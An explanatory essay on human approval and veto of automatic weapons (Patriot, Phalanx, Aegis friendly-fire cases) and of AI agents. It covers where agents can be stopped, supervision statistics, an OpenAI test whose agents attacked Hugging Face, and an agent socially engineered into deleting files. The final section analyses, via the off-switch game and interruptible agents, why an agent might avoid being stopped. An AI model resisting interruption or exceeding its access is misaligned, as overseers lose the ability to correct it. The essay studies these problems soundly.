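The directive may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. It gives little detail about what the update should contain, beyond ensuring the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It also calls for military AI to be controllable, defined as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A Phalanx in automatic mode would probably meet this definition, because it does not require that anyone be able to prevent a particular shot.

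The deadline fell in early September. On 16 September, Military Times still cited the 2023 directive as the current rule, which is weak evidence that the department had not published an update by then. No new text appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the exemption for point defence has changed.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. This is a good argument for a gun on the crew's own ship, since the crew suffers if the gun fails, but it is less reassuring for a weapon whose mistakes would mostly harm other people.

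### Do these weapons set a precedent?

Three limits make automatic naval guns easier to accept than other autonomous weapons. The guns' targets are objects, the area they cover is small, and crews use them in automatic mode only briefly. Navies have accepted these guns for more than 40 years, but because of these limits, that does not settle the argument about autonomous weapons in general. The table compares a ship's gun with a gun that protects a military base on the edge of a town from drones.

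| Limit | Ship's gun at sea | Anti-drone gun near a town |
|---|---|---|
| The targets are objects | Mostly, though an aircraft with people on board can meet the gun's conditions | Mostly, but helicopters and light aircraft use the same sky |
| The area is small | Yes, and it is usually empty sea | The range is short, but bullets and wreckage can fall on homes |
| The use is brief | Usually, because the crew can switch to automatic when danger is high | Often not, because drones may come at any time for months |

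So only the first limit largely holds near civilians, and even that depends on recognising the target correctly. Engineers can reduce some of the danger with rounds that explode in the air if they miss, so that fewer reach the ground intact, though wreckage from the target still falls. The US Army has used such rounds in a land version of the Phalanx against rockets and mortar shells since the Iraq war.

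A base also often has more time than a ship. A small drone flying at 30 metres a second takes 100 seconds to cover 3 km. In that time, a person can look at it through a camera, call the local airport and decide whether to shoot. If 50 drones arrive in the same 100 seconds, the person has only two seconds for each. A sensible rule would therefore require approval for single drones and allow automatic fire only during a mass attack. Jamming a drone's radio link is another option, and the directive does not require senior review for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects. However, jamming can disturb civilian signals, and the drone may still fall on somebody.

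The Pentagon is trying to field drone defences much faster. In a memo of 5 November, the defence secretary told officials to record as a "risk of inaction" any delay or denial of a request to use such defences (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). An earlier version of the policy called for legal reviews generally within 10 days, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Under that version, the armed services were also not to repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change created a new risk.

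These orders concern approval of the equipment, not of individual shots. The earlier version left the rules on operational use unchanged and did not authorise any compromise of public safety. Avoiding duplicate reviews is reasonable, but if people control an automatic weapon mainly by setting its limits in advance, these reviews are a large part of that control. Making officials explain every refusal will push them towards approval. Britain's aviation regulator wants to use the same kind of pressure to encourage caution, by making captains justify continuing an unstable landing approach.

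Weapons that search for targets depart further from the precedent. The Israeli Harpy drone, which dates from the early 1990s, finds and destroys enemy radars. Its targets are objects, but it covers a much larger area than a ship's gun and cannot use a target's approach as a sign of attack. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the commander's decision still covers any tank the drones then find. A ship's crew avoids most of this difficulty because it stays beside the gun and can switch it off when the situation changes.

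Speed is the main argument for automatic point defence, and is now also part of the argument for automating attacks. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous ones. But an attacker can often choose when to strike, so the need to respond within seconds, which justifies automatic fire against a missile approaching a ship, does little to justify it in a planned attack.

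### The Red Cross position and the UN talks

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that sets limits of this kind. In 2021 it proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For all others, states would limit the types of target, the area, duration and scale of use, and the situations in which the weapons are used, for example by allowing them only where no civilians are present. People would also have to supervise the weapons and be able to intervene and switch them off in time.

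A Phalanx on the open sea satisfies most of these limits, although the "in time" requirement is hard to meet for a single burst. Drone defence in a city does not satisfy the limit on civilians. Applied strictly, that limit would prevent a city from using automatic guns even during a mass attack on its own civilians, which few governments would accept. A better version would weigh the danger from falling bullets and wreckage against the danger from the drones.

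Governments have discussed such rules for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's November 2026 review conference, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed that the conference open negotiations on binding rules.

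The conference did not adopt their proposal. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that it ended on 21 November by giving the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations the month before.

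About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Any one of them could have blocked it, because the convention works by consensus. Point defence probably does not explain their opposition, because a treaty based on the ICRC's limits would still allow most ship and vehicle defences. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reported that Russia and the United States want more freedom to develop AI weapons. Until states agree on something more specific, the general laws of war apply. These require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. The operator of an automatic gun has to take those precautions before switching it on.

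## Missile defence over longer ranges: approving or vetoing each shot

The Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, can hit targets tens of kilometres away. Its crew may have minutes to decide about an aircraft, but often only seconds for a ballistic missile, which falls on its target at great speed after a rocket has carried it high into the air.

### The Patriot's two modes

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, first worked on the Patriot missile system in the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort a missile already in flight.

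Crews moved towards automatic mode against ballistic missiles because they had so little time to respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the radar picks up a missile 100 km away coming in at 1,500 metres a second, and the crew wants to hit it 20 km out. The missile reaches that point in 53 seconds. An interceptor that averages 1,000 metres a second needs 20 seconds to meet it, so the crew has 33 seconds to approve the shot. If five missiles arrive together, the crew has less than seven seconds for each. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second would give the same crew five minutes.

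The Patriot's designers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, which the United States briefly deployed against nuclear missiles in the 1970s. Once a person gave Safeguard permission to start, its computer ran most of the battle. Hawley thinks this was reasonable for a system meant to fight the first minutes of a nuclear war at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly there, and one missed warhead could destroy a city. The Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft, where radar objects are much harder to identify.

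When the Army fielded the Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scud missiles. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds they had hit, and there were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army nevertheless came out of the war confident in the system, kept using automatic mode, and reduced its crews' training and experience. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned against relying on that mode.

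### The British Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, two days after the invasion of Iraq began, two British Tornado jets were returning to their base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) describes the accident involving the second jet.

As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A symbol on the Patriot crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. Their "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment sent a coded radio challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew launched an interceptor in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both airmen in the Tornado.

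The Tornado had not replied because its IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery had never received the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. More information about the aircraft overhead would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado.

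The crew had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to fire early and trust the system, and waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real. The British board of inquiry also blamed the computer's criteria, which were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide. Criteria based on the weapons Iraq had would have made the mistake less likely without reducing the time the crew had to decide.

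Accounts differ on which mode the battery was using. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, while the Ministry of Defence writes that the crew launched the missile. Whether the crew approved the shot or failed to veto it, they relied on the computer's classification and had almost nothing to check it against.

### The order to bring launchers to ready

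After the Tornado's loss, commanders told Patriot units to put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". The order was meant to give commanders a second look at each target.

On 2 April, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who supervised several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

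The interceptor flew towards a missile that did not exist. Near the expected meeting point it switched on its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

With the launchers on standby, automatic mode in effect needed human approval to fire, but the step that gave approval looked like preparation. An officer who is unsure about a target will naturally get the launchers ready before deciding whether to fire. A separate control for permission to fire would have let the director do that.

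An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair. He thinks the board judged the evidence with hindsight, and that the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units' operations, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This made another accident much less likely, but permission would often have come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned how much the rule would have weakened the defence against them.

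### Two engagements in eleven

American Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft during the invasion, so 18 per cent of their targets were friendly (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, nevertheless called the defence against missiles a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine interceptions as successes and the ninth as probable, and none of the nine missiles did any damage.

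Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so a pilot taking off faced roughly a 1 in 20,000 chance of being shot down by a Patriot. For an officer deciding whether to fire, the relevant figure is the share of Patriot targets that were friendly, which was almost one in five.

Even a computer that mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile would give about four false alarms in 41,000 flights. If it also detected nine real missiles, nearly a third of its alarms would be false.

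It is unclear whether human approval would have done better overall. Suppose a person approving each shot had caught one of the two mistakes, and that losing an aircraft does as much harm as letting a missile through. Approval would then have reduced total harm only if it made none of the nine interceptions too late. Commanders also feared chemical warheads, which would have made letting a missile through much worse than losing an aircraft.

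#### What the reviews recommended

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls. The main IFF system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Air defence units did not share what they knew, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". And the Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, did not suit a war with more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training, and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft.

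Hawley put more weight on the crews and the Army's culture. Trainers had drilled crews in routines instead of teaching them to question the computer, and the Army placed inexperienced people in key positions. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at tracking aircraft. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's review, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

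Hawley's diagnosis makes the Board's remedy look harder. He argues that an automatic system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. He also doubts that even good training makes people reliable supervisors, for reasons much like those found in the vigilance experiments. US policy required "positive human control" of such weapons, but he had seen officials accept having somebody at the console as enough. He still supports automatic mode against a mass missile attack. For other uses, he wants crews who have practised on hard cases long enough to learn when to trust the system. The Army added some of this training after 2003, but in 2017 he wrote that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

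Better training might well have saved the Tornado, because a sceptical crew could have used their minute to wait for its path to change. It is less clear that training would have saved the F/A-18, because a false track can fool even an attentive operator. The surest check would have been to ask whether any other radar could detect the missile, so the Board's call for better links between units seems more useful in that case than a more alert operator.

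### USS Vincennes

Accidents also happen when people make the whole decision. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking Iranian F-14 fighter. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. Two missiles destroyed the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

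The ship's computers had recorded the flight correctly. The aircraft was climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian IFF code. But sailors told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and speeding up. One of them had also picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, and attributed it to the airliner. The Navy's investigation concluded that the crew, under great stress, had unconsciously fitted the data to the attack they expected.

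The captain also had reason to fear waiting too long, because the crew of USS Stark had done so the year before. The airliner did not answer his ship's radio warnings, but some of them went out on a military frequency that it could not receive.

The large screens in the control room did not show altitude, so sailors had to read it from smaller displays and compare successive numbers. An arrow showing that the aircraft was climbing might have prevented the shot. A second opinion might also have prevented it, because the captain of USS Sides, a nearby frigate, had tracked the same aircraft and decided it was not a threat.

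A computer that fired only at descending aircraft would have spared Flight 655, but not the Tornado, which was descending to land. This makes it hard to draw a general lesson from the Vincennes about whether people or computers should decide, but the case clearly shows that people can't reliably judge whether to approve a shot without accurate information.

### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier's group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that night, and the Houthis had fired back with drones and missiles sooner than expected. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the cruiser's crew identified the jet as a Houthi anti-ship missile.

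The jet's two crew members watched the missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. About a minute later, the Gettysburg fired at a second F/A-18, whose pilot used full power to get away. The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet. The ship had targeted a third jet but did not fire.

The Gettysburg's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing intermittently for weeks, and Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The sailors on watch did not know about the IFF fault because nobody had properly reported it. The crew wrongly believed that their identification systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the two jets appeared as "unknown" instead of "friendly".

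A veto was available but came far too late. Somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", yet the officer on watch for the carrier group took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. To protect the second jet, the order had to come within about a minute of the first shot. The cruiser's crew ignored or did not hear calls to stop.

Investigators blamed the captain for firing but found that people at many levels could have prevented it. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group, although it was responsible for the group's air defence. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also cites a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough. Sailors who were as mistaken as he was about what was in the sky would have found that difficult. Telling them plainly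 that the IFF was broken would probably have helped more, because they would then have known that an aircraft's failure to reply meant very little.

The Navy found that the same IFF problem affected other ships. It has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis, the combat system that the Gettysburg and many other warships use, and has begun 15 training initiatives.

### Friendly fire in 2026

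On 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, three American F-15E fighters crashed in Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones (Britzky, Regan and colleagues, 2026, *Three US fighter jets accidentally shot down by Kuwaiti air defenses*).

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was believed to be responsible for the shootdown. If so, a pilot fired the missiles and automatic fire was not involved, though many readers probably pictured a missile battery like the Patriot. There appears to be no final public finding.

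In December 2026, an American F-16 went down over the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot survived. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Probes Alarming New Theory in F-16 Downing* reported that officials were investigating friendly fire, possibly from another American fighter, but had not ruled out enemy fire or mechanical failure. One official said near misses between friendly forces had been common there because pilots have to fly close to the drones and missiles they are chasing.

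These cases are too uncertain to count as evidence for or against automation, but they suggest that crowded airspace is dangerous however a military divides the decision to fire between people and computers.

### Hitting a missile while its engine burns

An intercontinental missile flies for about half an hour but burns its engines for only the first three to five minutes. During this boost phase it is bright and easy to follow, and it has not yet released its warheads or any decoys. That makes it an attractive target, but an interceptor has to reach it before the engines stop.

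In 2003 the American Physical Society studied boost-phase defence, which means shooting down a missile while its engines are still burning. It estimated that a solid-fuel missile would burn for about three minutes and a liquid-fuel one for about four. Sensors would need most of the first minute to detect the launch and work out where the missile was going. The interceptor's flight would take nearly all the remaining time. The society concluded that boost-phase defence against solid-fuel missiles was unlikely to be practical, wherever the interceptors were based.

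Time spent on a decision greatly increases the number of orbiting interceptors a defender needs. Interceptors circle the earth, so only a few are near any launch site at a given moment. Halving the time an interceptor has to fly halves the distance it can reach, so each one covers a quarter of the area and the defender needs four times as many. The figures in the table are based on an assumed two minutes remaining once the sensors have a track, and they leave out the time the interceptor takes to speed up.

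| Time spent deciding | Time left to fly | Area each interceptor covers | Interceptors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 seconds | 100 per cent | 1 times |
| 30 seconds | 90 seconds | 56 per cent | 1.8 times |
| 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 25 per cent | 4 times |
| 90 seconds | 30 seconds | 6 per cent | 16 times |

In 2025, the American Physical Society estimated that stopping ten solid-fuel North Korean missiles launched in quick succession would take about 16,000 interceptors in orbit. Requiring a person to approve each shot would add thousands more.

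The main danger of automatic fire here is that the system might mistake a space launch for an attack and destroy a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts. Governments usually announce space launches, so an operator could prevent many such mistakes by setting the system beforehand to ignore launches from a certain site during a certain hour, much as a ship's crew blocks its gun from firing towards friendly ships. This would not help with an unannounced launch, and an enemy might falsely announce a space launch to disguise an attack.

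### Golden Dome

These questions are now practical because the United States plans to build such a system. President Trump's executive order of January 2025, which began the programme now called Golden Dome, calls for interceptors in space that can hit missiles in the boost phase. It does not specify whether a person must approve a shot. Public descriptions of the programme have mostly covered its sensors, interceptors and cost, so it is unclear what role officials intend for people.

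American commanders argued for less human approval before Golden Dome existed. At a Senate hearing in 2020, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who then led the defence of North America against air and missile attack, said the military had to get away from "human in the loop", or sometimes "the human is the loop". FedScoop's *AI needs humans ‘on the loop’ not ‘in the loop’* reports that he wanted automated systems to respond without prior approval while people kept oversight. His main reason was the speed of new weapons, especially manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles.

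An operator of boost-phase interceptors would probably be on the loop in name only, like a sailor watching a Phalanx in automatic mode, but might still be able to abort an interceptor in flight if the designers allowed it. The Pentagon's exemption of point defence from senior review probably would not cover orbiting interceptors, since they would hardly count as local defence.

A missile defence system with several layers can use different approval rules for each. After its engines stop, an intercontinental missile coasts through space for about 20 minutes. That is long enough for a person to compare reports from several sensors and approve a shot, although decoys make the target harder to identify. Requiring human approval therefore weakens the defence much less in this phase than in the boost phase.

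### Stanislav Petrov and the decision to retaliate

A warning of a missile attack can lead a government to retaliate as well as to intercept. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would attack with far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the system because it was new. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites' sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

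Petrov could not have launched missiles himself. His job was to report, and his superiors might have doubted the warning even if he had passed it on as real. He later said he had not been certain the warning was false. It is therefore hard to know how close the world came to nuclear war, but his report removed one very dangerous way for it to start.

Suppose the same warning had gone to a person in charge of interceptors. Waiting for the ground radars would have ruled out a boost-phase interception, because they cannot see a distant missile until it rises above the horizon. Firing at once would have wasted some interceptors on a false alarm caused by sunlight. Since that loss is so small, there is a good argument for letting a computer fire.

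The balance is reversed for retaliation. A mistaken retaliation could kill millions of people, while a delay does little harm to a country whose submarines survive an attack, because it can still retaliate hours or days later. Under the earlier approval formula, human approval is therefore worth having even if the person is slow and often doubts real warnings.

Land-based missiles weaken this argument somewhat. An attack could destroy them in their silos, so leaders may feel they have to launch within minutes or lose them. This pressure is greatest for a country that keeps all its nuclear weapons in places its enemy knows. A country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate after losing its silos, though with fewer missiles, so waiting is much safer.

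However, launching an interceptor could also risk retaliation, because another country might mistake it for an attacking missile. In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Yeltsin before the rocket fell into the sea. A computer that fired large interceptors at a false target could set off a similar alarm in another country, where someone in Petrov's position would have to judge whether it was real.

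## Software agents: stopping a system spread over many computers

A software agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by using tools such as code, browsers and accounts. It usually runs on computers that belong to several companies, so often no single company can stop all of it, whereas a ship's crew can switch off its gun because they are nearby.

Perez divides an agent into two parts, a model and an ordinary program. The model, such as Claude or GPT, only produces output. The program gives the model its task, reads the reply and carries out any instructions in it, using credentials such as passwords and digital keys. If the model writes an instruction to send an email, no email is sent until the program sends it. This makes agents easier to stop than they may seem, because engineers already know how to stop ordinary programs.

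### What each stop leaves running

An agent that buys steel for a factory might confuse kilograms with tonnes and order a thousand times too much. The table, adapted from Perez's list, shows where someone can halt an agent.

| Stop | Who usually controls it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| End the program's process | The factory, or the cloud company whose server runs the program | Orders already sent, and any other copy of the program |
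| Revoke the credentials | The factory, or the service that issued them | The program, which may try another account or supplier |
| Cut the network access | The factory or the cloud company | Work on the local computer, and jobs already handed to other services |
| Withdraw the model | The company that provides the model | The program, with its earlier instructions still in progress |
| Withhold the processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Everything on chips already in use, since export controls cover only buying them |
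| Cut the power | The data centre or the electricity company | Copies elsewhere, and everything the agent has already done |

If the factory ends the process, the agent places no new orders, but the bank may still make a payment that the agent scheduled for tonight. If the factory only revokes the agent's password for one supplier's website, the agent may go to a second supplier. Only the model's provider can withdraw the model, which would stop the agent from making new decisions but would also cut off many other customers.

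None of these stops cancels the steel already on order. The factory's staff have to call the suppliers and the bank.

The order of the steps matters, as it does in a chemical plant. The factory should probably revoke the credentials before ending the process, because this also blocks any copy of the program that uses them. Cutting the power can corrupt the agent's logs, which staff need to find out what it ordered.

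The agent's controls also have to check who is giving the order to stop, because an agent that obeys every stop command is easy to sabotage. Perez recounts a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator's privileges because a stranger posing as its owner told it to.

### How people supervise agents in use

Anthropic, which makes Claude, has released some of the most detailed public figures on how people supervise agents, and they describe its own products. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Much of the data comes from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software.

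Anthropic measures Claude's work in turns. A turn begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, Claude asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. By January 2026, the longest 0.1 per cent of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, while the cutoff three months earlier was less than 25 minutes. Few people would watch a screen closely for 45 minutes.

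At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. As people gained experience, many of them moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed (being "on the loop").

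Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same data that experienced users do not step in much more often. The reasons for interrupting support this more cautious reading. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These reasons mostly suggest that people were trying to get a job done, so the interruption rate is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous action.

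Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop "in some way", which is a much looser standard than approving each action. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67 per cent) than in the simplest ones (87 per cent). Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

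Claude itself made these classifications, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the conversations by hand. The data cover only Anthropic's models, and Anthropic cannot see whether a customer's staff review an agent's work later.

### Replacing approval with an automatic check

When a system asks for approval before each action, people can stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". In August 2026 Anthropic made an automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. The check blocks actions it classifies as destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

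Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of these requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. But 25 per cent of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed, which means many users had stopped reviewing individual actions.

An experiment gives better evidence. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on a coding task, and at one point replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers did not know what the study was measuring, and approving the request did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected the request. The automatic check blocked 937 of the commands, or 89 per cent.

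The people caught only six commands that the automatic check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. The share of dangerous commands they rejected also fell, from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, so 13.6 per cent may be too low for ordinary users. Anthropic also published these figures to justify a change to its product, and its announcement doesn't include how often the check blocks harmless commands, which is needed to judge any supervisor. Still, the gap is so large that the main result is probably right for routine commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

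The company's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence, because users chose between manual approval and the automatic check and may have chosen manual approval for riskier jobs. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check.

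People pay much more attention to plans. When Claude presented a plan for approval, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time, though they may have rejected some safe plans because they wanted something else. A plan is short enough to read, and users see it before the agent acts, much as a ship's crew decides to put a gun in automatic mode before it fires. For most agents, the best arrangement is probably for a person to approve the plan, set the limits and approve the few actions that nobody can undo, while software checks every action. Otherwise, someone supervising many agents at once would run into the same fan-out limit as a robotaxi company.

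### Two stops in the summer of 2026

Gaube and colleagues point out that intervening requires recognising that action is needed and having the control to take it. In July 2026, one company knew about an attack by software agents, but another controlled the agents.

OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' hacking abilities. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of the agents in the test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. These dates come from OpenAI's technical report, published in August.

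Hugging Face was entitled to defend its own computers, but it could not end the agents' processes or withdraw their model. OpenAI could do both, but did not know that there was anything to stop. If the agents had attacked a second company in the meantime, that company would probably have had to defend itself without OpenAI's help. A reliable way to trace an agent to its operator would have shortened the delay, but more human approval at Hugging Face would not have, because Hugging Face did not operate the agents.

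The other case was a dispute about authority. On 9 June, Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

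Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios reported that the company had 90 minutes to comply. The government cited a weakness in the safeguards but, according to Perez, disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic argued that the weakness was narrow and already known, but complied. After it strengthened the safeguards, access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release on 1 July.

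This stop was fast because one company controlled access to the models. It was also much broader than the order required, and American users lost access for up to 19 days because of a rule about foreigners. No one can tell from the public record whether this was a false stop. The government had to base the order on export controls because the United States has no law for halting an AI system in use. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear technical grounds. That request is reasonable if the process can still produce an order within hours.

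### Why an agent might avoid a stop

The last premise in the case for a human supervisor is that the machine does not work against the intervention. This may be false for an agent that plans ahead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) analysed this problem in *The Off-Switch Game*. A machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person allow or veto it. Its only goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure what that is. Suppose it estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Switching itself off is worth 0.

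If the machine acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it defers to a person who never makes a mistake, the person allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does better by leaving the off switch alone, because the person who can veto its actions has information that it lacks.

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

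0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e

Deferring is worth more than acting without asking, which is worth 2, only if the person's error rate, e, is below 0.4. If the person errs 10 per cent of the time, deferring is worth 5, so the machine should defer. The machine should act without asking if the person errs half the time, because deferring is then worth only 1.

In this example, the limit of 0.4 equals the machine's estimate of the chance that its action is bad. The limit matches that estimate whenever the gain and the loss are equal and the machine rates the action as more likely good than bad. A machine that is 99 per cent sure its action is good should therefore defer only to a person who errs less than 1 per cent of the time. This is a good rule if the machine's confidence is justified, but it gives a machine the least reason to accept a veto when it is confidently wrong.

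The result also depends on the machine having the same goal as the person. Suppose its designers instead gave it a fixed score of 10 for finishing the task, whatever the consequences. Acting at once would then score 10, while deferring to the faultless person would score an average of 6, because that person blocks the action 40 per cent of the time. The veto would lower the machine's average score and give it no useful information.

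In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied machines that learn by trial and error from rewards. In one example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside, which earns a larger reward because it is more important. When it rains, a person stops the robot from working outside. If, in an invented case, the robot earns 1 point for an indoor job and 1.5 for an outdoor one, but a person interrupts half the outdoor jobs and those earn nothing, outdoor jobs average only 0.75 points. The robot may then learn to stay indoors even in good weather.

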